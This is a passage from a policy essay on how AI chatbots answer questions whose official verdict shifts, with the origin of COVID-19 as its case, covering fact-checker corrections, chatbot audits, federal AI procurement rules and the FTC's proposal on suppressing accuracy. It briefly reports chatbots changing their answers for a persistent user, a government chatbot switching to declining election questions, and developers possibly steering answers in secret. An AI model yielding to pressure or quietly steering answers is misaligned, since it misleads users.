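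These answers can change within minutes if the approved page changes or somebody adds a site to the list. If neither happens, the old page can mislead the model, because models tend to rely on the text they are given. Jiang and colleagues tested several models, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers matched current facts more often than BoolQ's old answer key, by 2.7 points. When they gave it the background passages that come with the test, its answers matched the old key more often, by 12.2 points.

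### NewsGuard's corrected labels

An evaluator's list can contain errors even when its policy is sound, as happened at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard writes a "Nutrition Label" for each site explaining its rating. Its policy was to call the lab-leak hypothesis unsubstantiated and to reserve "false" for claims it could disprove. In June 2021, three weeks after Facebook's reversal, it reviewed the 246 labels that mentioned claims about the virus's origin. NewsGuard's *Coronavirus Misinformation Tracking Center* reports that 21 of them, or 8.5%, had not followed the policy.

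Some of the 21 labels called the lab leak a "conspiracy theory" or wrongly described what a site had said. Others grouped the lab leak with the man-made claim without explaining that NewsGuard considered only the man-made claim false. The company apologised and corrected all 21. It said that no site had received its worst rating, red, solely for saying that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, is much less forgiving. It was in a dispute with NewsGuard, which was reviewing AIER's website at the time. AIER wrongly treats the 225 labels as cases in which NewsGuard marked sites down for mentioning a lab leak. But it also cites a case from February 2020, when a NewsGuard editor demanded that a medical news site correct or retract a headline saying the virus "may have leaked" from a Chinese laboratory. The headline stated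 a possibility, which NewsGuard's own policy should have allowed.

AIER also complains that NewsGuard never published a list of the corrected labels. This matters more when machines use the ratings. The data NewsGuard licenses to other companies includes a database of false claims, which is designed to help software detect them. Anyone who had copied the labels in 2020 could learn from the public note that 21 were wrong, but not which ones.

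PolitiFact withdrew its verdict on the man-made claim in May 2021, but NewsGuard did not. NewsGuard later called a leak from the Wuhan laboratory "an open question" while citing an overwhelming expert consensus that the virus shows no sign of deliberate manufacture. Both fact-checkers were careful, yet a grader trained on one would have learned a different answer from a grader trained on the other.

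### Tests on recent and corrected claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* judged chatbots' answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, for a total of 180 answers.

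An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots' answers met all three criteria about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries at the top of search results met them less often, and Bing's did so less than half the time.

The result is encouraging, but none of the 15 stories had ever been the accepted view. The audit tested whether chatbots resist new propaganda, and a chatbot could do that well while still repeating an outdated official view. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), in which 11 chatbots repeated ten provably false claims more than 28% of the time, has the same limitation.

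Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Most of the failures must therefore have involved only bias or sourcing, on which another judge might well have disagreed. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that many of the wrong or biased answers sounded misleadingly confident, the fault that a standard based on confidence is meant to catch.

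The closest thing to a test of delay comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. In February 2026 it began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question just before it published a fact-check, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. All the models that had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real gave correct answers after publication. But two Gemini models still called an AI-generated image of the Earth a real photograph from the Artemis II mission, and Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

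Some corrections came within days and cited Full Fact's article. Retraining takes much longer, which suggests that the corrections came from search. But Full Fact reported the errors it found without the total number of questions, so its results don't give an error rate. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. OpenAI made a similar complaint, and added that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

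These corrections were also easy in one respect, because each false claim had a single new page that refuted it. The standing of the lab-leak hypothesis, by contrast, changed through dozens of statements, many of which contradicted one another.

### What models answer about the origin of COVID-19

No one appears to have systematically studied how AI models answer questions about where COVID-19 came from, either at a single point or over time. The only evidence comes from small demonstrations, and it is weak.

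For *Was Covid-19 created in a lab?*, the software vendor Opper put that question to six models in 2026 and had each vote yes or no. All six voted no. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also explained that an accidental leak of a natural virus was a separate matter, a distinction that Facebook's staff had often missed. The unanimous "no" isn't necessarily out of date, because official opinion of the man-made claim has hardly changed. But a user who tried all six models for a second opinion would have got the same answer from each.

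Two of the answers seem to contain outdated verdicts. Grok 4.1 Fast described the FBI and the Energy Department as outliers with low confidence. The FBI's confidence was moderate, and the CIA had joined them in January 2025, more than a year earlier. Sonar Pro, which cited web pages, said that the US intelligence director's office considered natural emergence probable, and did not mention the three agencies that leaned the other way. So access to the web didn't ensure a current answer. Opper asked each model only one question, about a different claim, and newer models may do better.

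Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs* describes putting the wider question to three chatbots. Gemini said that the evidence strongly favoured a natural origin and cited Wikipedia, ChatGPT leaned the same way, and Grok was more neutral. After some argument, Gemini and ChatGPT moved towards the writer's view that a laboratory leak was at least as likely.

When a chatbot changes its answer after a user objects, the reason is unclear. The writer may have had good points, but a model that changes its answer for anyone who persists would also have done so for someone arguing for an animal source or a bioweapon. Users can dispute a chatbot's answer, which they can't do with a post that Facebook has deleted, but as the writer says, most people accept the first answer.

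### Do search and quick updates lower the hazard?

Some good evidence supports the view that AI lowers the hazard. In NPR's audit, chatbots challenged a false story more often than a page of ordinary search results did. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when he looks for sources outside his own field. The tools sometimes assess a source's credibility, and one found him a refutation that existed only in Turkish. He also finds that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer.

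Companies can also change answers quickly. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the questions NPR had reported as failures, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. These fixes may not work when someone words the question differently, but they took far less time than retraining a model would.

A fast change is not always a correction, though. On its first day, America.gov told users that official assessments of the 2020 election had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings, and that the White House didn't immediately comment. Facebook announced its reversal,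 but someone who asked America.gov only on the second day would not have known that the answer had changed.

Citing both sides doesn't always help much either. In NPR's audit, Meta AI treated an invented French magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and mentioned its doubts only in the sixth paragraph. NPR also reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Readers who see a link beside a sentence will reasonably assume that the source supports it.

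The biggest weakness in the reply is that search helps only after somebody has published the correction. An assistant searching the web in January 2021 would have found the letter in The Lancet, "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" and many fact-checks, and it could have summarised them accurately. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are abundant, and that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training text. Errors in a mistaken fact-check would presumably reach a model's answers in the same way.

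AI therefore probably helps people abandon an old verdict sooner once its public standing has changed, at least if the model searches freely. It offers much less protection while a consensus is still premature. It may even make that period worse if people now read one summary when they would once have come across a dissenting article. The network models suggest that such a loss of variety can matter on hard problems. A rule that punished dissent would add to the loss by removing whatever variety there was between companies' models. A rule that judged only confidence would add less to it, because a model could still mention the minority view and give its probability.

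### Measuring the delay

The missing measurement is how long AI answers take to change after a claim's standing changes. Researchers would have to keep a dated record of the main assistants' answers to a fixed set of questions, including some about claims whose standing never changes, to separate real updates from random variation. They would have to ask each question many times, in several wordings and languages. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese, which is a concern for questions about Wuhan.

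Events in 2021 offer a rough benchmark for how quickly AI assistants should update. Facebook dropped its rule 57 days after the WHO's director-general called for more work on the laboratory hypothesis, and NewsGuard announced its corrections after 79 days. If assistants with web access typically updated their answers within a week of a similar shift, the case for deferring to expert bodies and revising when they do would be much stronger for AI than it was for Facebook. The critics of enforced verdicts would have the better argument if the assistants took six months.

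A single average could mislead. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask about a claim whose status has just changed. An assistant that gives everyone the old verdict for ten days and then switches completely produces 100,000 outdated answers. A second assistant corrects 95% of its answers at once but keeps giving the old verdict to 5% of users for 300 days, which produces 150,000. The record would need to include the share of outdated answers over time and how confident each one sounds, since an outdated denial does less damage if it is worded tentatively.

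Researchers could do part of this work before the next reversal. They can still download many older models in their original form. By asking each one about the virus's origin with web access switched off, they could trace how quickly the changes of 2021, 2023 and 2025 entered training text.

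## What a standard should do when authorities conflict or change hands

Measuring how quickly AI assistants adopt a new verdict assumes that official bodies agree on one, and they don't agree about the origin of COVID-19. The White House presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, while the WHO's advisers say the available evidence favours spillover from animals and leave the question open. Whoever writes a rule requiring assistants to follow authoritative sources has to specify which ones, and a government will probably choose itself.

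Choosing the US government as the authority wouldn't produce a single answer. Its intelligence agencies still disagreed in January 2025, and none was as certain as the White House page.

Official positions can also change when governments do. An assistant that followed the most prominent US statement would have told users in August 2021 that intelligence agencies were divided on the virus's origin, and since April 2025 that it leaked from a laboratory. A new administration could reverse that answer in January 2029 by editing a web page.

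Conflicts between authorities are hardest for people who would defer to expert bodies, because they have to say which body prevails. Critics of enforced verdicts can treat the disagreement as proof that the question is open, but then any government can reopen a settled question by contradicting everyone else. People who would judge an AI's confidence don't need to choose between the authorities, but they still have to decide how much a presidential web page should change an evaluator's estimate.

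### Rules for the models the US government buys

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Office of Management and Budget director Russell Vought (2025) quotes the order's two principles and explains how agencies should apply them.

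The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The wording of the first principle suits the origin of COVID-19 well. The information is incomplete because China has withheld records, and the bodies that have studied the available evidence contradict one another. But much depends on what counts as "reliable", and Vought neither names a body to decide that nor lists approved sources. The agency buying the model judges whether it complies, mostly from the seller's documents.

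Every seller must provide a policy on acceptable use, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for more, including the developer's instructions for when reliable information conflicts, the results of bias tests, and features that make the model cite its sources. Agencies must let their staff report answers that violate the principles. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

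A health agency that considers the White House page reliable and the WHO discredited would see no contradiction among reliable sources, and could fault a model for calling the origin unresolved. A science agency that trusts the WHO's advisers could fault the same model if it stated a laboratory leak as fact. Vought does not set up a separate body to settle such differences.

The memo applies only to government purchases, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that the order may be lawful within those limits, because a government can generally choose what speech it adopts as its own, but they object to applying the same ideas to products that everyone else uses.

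### The FTC's proposal for everyone else

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued his memo. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models. One concern was state laws that might require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". After a 2–0 vote, the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement on 1 July explaining how it plans to use its existing powers.

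Reed Smith (2026) explains that, under those powers, a company deceives consumers if a material claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable person. The FTC argues that people expect AI systems to be accurate unless a company tells them otherwise. According to Steptoe (2026), the FTC therefore thinks a company that deliberately steers a model away from what users expect may be deceiving them, whatever its motive. This doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) notes that the FTC attributes "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce unintentionally, to technical limits rather than design decisions.

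A company can pursue other aims if it discloses them. But Arnold & Porter (2026) point out that the disclosure may have to be prominent and persistent, and a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. A company would probably be safe if it announced clearly and repeatedly that its assistant follows the WHO on health questions, but it might not be if it gave the assistant that instruction secretly.

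The FTC would first decide whether a company had steered its model and misled people, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. The commissioners may not be neutral on the origin of the virus. Their chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said public comments would help them write a final policy that advances President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, and Trump's White House has already declared where the virus came from.

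The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to be final. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal.

The proposal also creates a possible conflict between federal and state law. It singles out Colorado's AI law, which the FTC thinks may push companies to suppress accurate answers so that their systems don't disadvantage particular groups. The FTC says federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict, and that obeying the state would not excuse a company that deceives consumers. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) counters that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that only Congress can override state law. The International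 Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey federal law as well.

Rules about disputed facts could cause that conflict. California once barred doctors from giving patients COVID-19 advice that contradicted the scientific consensus. If a state imposed a similar rule on chatbots, the FTC could consider a company deceptive for obeying it without telling users.

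### Three answers to one question

Suppose three assistants answer the question "Where did COVID-19 come from?" The first says that the virus passed to people from an animal, and the second says that it leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. The third says that nobody has established the origin. It adds that in June 2025 the WHO's advisers found that the evidence best supported an animal source but could not rule out a laboratory accident. It also says that the CIA leans towards a research-related origin with low confidence and that the White House states a laboratory leak as fact.

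| Rule | Spillover as fact | Laboratory leak as fact | Unresolved, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14319 and M-26-04, as written | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| FTC proposal | Passes unless the company secretly steered it | Passes unless the company secretly steered it | Passes unless the company secretly steered it |
| Follow the WHO's advisers | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Follow the White House | Fails | Passes | Fails |
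| Judge confidence | Usually fails | Usually fails | Passes |

The first row assumes an agency that considers both the WHO's advisers and the US intelligence agencies reliable. An agency that trusted only the White House would in effect apply the fourth row.

The FTC's proposal gives the same result for all three answers because it concerns how a company produced an answer. If the first assistant says "an animal" because that was the majority view in its training text, it may be overconfident, but nobody has steered it toward that answer. If its developer had secretly forbidden it to mention laboratories, for fear of encouraging racism, the FTC could call that deception even if the virus did come from an animal.

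The same reasoning applies to a developer that quietly told its assistant to assert a laboratory leak to win federal contracts. It could even apply to the third answer, if a company made its assistant sound more doubtful than the evidence warranted to avoid criticism. Steptoe lists public pressure over politically sensitive answers among the motives for steering that the FTC has in mind. The theory is therefore even-handed in principle, but commissioners who describe their policy as advancing the president's goals seem unlikely to pursue a company for agreeing with him.

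A rule based on the WHO's advisers gives a sensible result now because their verdict is cautious, unlike the joint team's in 2021. The third answer passes today because it reports which way the advisers lean. If it said only that experts disagree, it would leave out that part of their verdict.

The result under a confidence rule depends on how much overstatement the evaluator tolerates. In the earlier illustration, an informed person might give a laboratory leak a probability between 0.10 and 0.60. A flat claim of spillover implies a leak probability of 0, which is 0.10 below that range, while a flat claim of a leak implies a probability of 1, which is 0.40 above it. An evaluator that tolerates a gap of 0.30 would accept the first claim and reject the second, and people who favour the laboratory explanation would reasonably call that unfair.

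Reducing the tolerance to 0.05 makes both flat claims fail. But if the evaluator then counts Weissman's estimate of nearly 99% as reasonable, the top of the range rises to 0.99, and the flat claim of a leak passes while the flat claim of spillover still fails. Under a confidence rule, the evaluator doesn't have to choose between the White House and the WHO, but must still choose whose estimates count as informed.

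### Can the FTC police steering without judging truth?

A hidden instruction can mislead users whatever the truth turns out to be. If a company advertised an assistant that follows the evidence but secretly forbade it to discuss laboratory accidents, the FTC could in principle prove the deception from the company's own files, without knowing where the virus came from. Facebook's internal emails similarly showed why it had banned the claim that the virus was man-made.

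In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy without judging accuracy. They recall a 2004 petition asking the agency to investigate Fox News for its slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because he saw no way to assess the petition without assessing the news.

They also cite *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021), which concerned a book about diabetes. The court refused to judge the book's medical claims but found two misrepresentations in its advertising that the FTC could challenge. By analogy, the FTC could act against a company that falsely advertised that the WHO had approved its chatbot, but probably not over what the chatbot said about the virus. Free Press (2026) makes the related point that the agency's recent AI cases concerned deceptive marketing of AI tools.

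Szóka and his co-authors are right about cases where the only evidence is a chatbot's answers. Nobody can tell that a model has departed from the accurate answer about COVID-19 without some idea of what that answer is. Their objection is weaker where a company's files contradict its advertising. Even then, someone has to decide which instructions distort a model and which help it. Telling an assistant to mention the WHO first could do either, and according to Szóka and his co-authors, the draft has a footnote conceding that the line "may be difficult to draw".

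The line is hard to draw partly because no unaltered model exists to compare with. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation explain that a model trained only on large amounts of text is unsuitable for many useful tasks. Developers then train it further, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and this involves human judgement throughout. The three groups accept that an individual statement can be accurate or inaccurate, but they think it doesn't make sense to call a whole model accurate or inaccurate. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) makes the same criticism.

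ICLE agrees with the FTC that AI companies must obey the law on deception, but doubts that they have promised anything the agency could hold them to. OpenAI has said that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and other companies tell users to check what their chatbots say. The FTC's position on buried disclosures is a partial answer, since few people read the terms of service. Still, warning users about random errors doesn't disclose a company's deliberate decision to take sides.

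ICLE also trusts competition to discipline companies. When Google's chatbot produced ideologically charged falsehoods, public criticism led the company to revise it quickly. This pressure works when users can see that an answer is wrong, but on the origin of COVID-19, users who switch assistants may be looking for one that agrees with them.

The three civil liberties groups raise the objection most relevant to a change of government. They warn that future commissioners could use the same power to declare that a model suppresses accuracy on climate science, vaccine safety or American history, and say they would oppose that just as firmly. In early 2021, commissioners with this power might have considered an assistant distorted if it took a laboratory accident seriously, because the best-known scientific statements dismissed one. In 2026, they might say the same of an assistant that doubts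 the leak.

Critics with very different politics opposed the proposal. *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, by Purnell and Thierer for a free-market think tank, warns that the proposal could open a "Pandora's Box". The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's concern about state laws and free speech but urges the agency to restrain itself. People who disagree about which government is biased can still agree that none should have this power, though such broad opposition doesn't prove that the critics are right about the law.

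### Remedies for conflicting sources

The simplest remedy is to name the source of a verdict and its date. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called the FTC's proposal an important step and recommends a version of this remedy in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial government, and points out that this wouldn't require companies to decide whether the material is true.

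Under FDD's proposal, an assistant would have to flag a denial from Beijing but not the White House page. Vought's memo has a similar gap, because it lets agencies ask what a developer changed to comply with regulations from any government except the US federal government. A rule that covered every government would be fairer and barely harder to follow.

The label should also be part of the answer itself. FDD cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on the sources in an AI summary only 1% of the time. But even with a prominent label, users can't see what an answer omits. An assistant can accurately say that, according to the White House, the virus leaked from a laboratory, and still leave users unaware that the WHO's advisers disagree.

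Reporting the disagreement corrects this omission. It also protects users when a new president takes office, because the new administration's statement is added to the earlier ones and doesn't replace them. But any government can create a disagreement by publishing a web page. If a health agency declared a well-tested vaccine unsafe without new evidence, an assistant that simply reported both sides would mislead people. The assistant should therefore say what each body based its view on. For COVID-19's origin, it could say that the advisers reviewed the published research and that the White House cited no new finding that would settle the question.

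An evaluator could go further and weigh each body by its access to evidence and its independence. Suppose it scores both between 0 and 1 and multiplies them to get a weight. All the numbers here are invented, including the probabilities, since neither the WHO's advisers nor the CIA published one:

| Body | Access | Independence | Weight | Probability of a laboratory leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's advisers | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
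| CIA | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| White House | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A plain average of the three probabilities is 58%. The weighted average is

(0.40 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.07 × 1.00) / 0.82 ≈ 0.42, or 42%.

But if an evaluator gives the White House the same independence score as the WHO's advisers, the figure rises to about 64%. If the White House merely relied on the CIA's intelligence, the evaluator should give it no separate weight, and the figure falls to 36%. The method is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, but they would then have the same political argument about the scores. An assistant would probably do better to describe each body's access and independence in words than to give users a number calculated this way.

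The last remedy bars any government from being the only source on a matter in which it has a stake. The two governments most involved both have a stake in the origin of COVID-19, because an accident in Wuhan would embarrass China, and US agencies funded research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. An assistant could still quote either government, but it would also have to cite a body that neither controls.

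This rule doesn't require anyone to score independence precisely, and it works the same way whoever wins an election. But it would be impractical to apply it to every subject. Governments have a stake in their unemployment figures, for example, and are often the only source for them. A narrower version would apply only when a competent outside body publicly disagrees or says the evidence is insufficient. That covers the origin of COVID-19, but someone would still have to decide which bodies are competent. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the premature consensus of 2020, since some of the most overconfident statements came from scientists outside government.

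America.gov, which uses only official government sources, would break this rule in what it says about the origin of COVID-19. It could comply by adding the WHO advisers' report, but a government has little reason to impose such a rule on itself. Private developers could adopt the rule without anyone's permission. A developer that sells to federal agencies might hesitate, because an agency that trusts only the White House could treat the added doubt as a breach of the truth-seeking principle.
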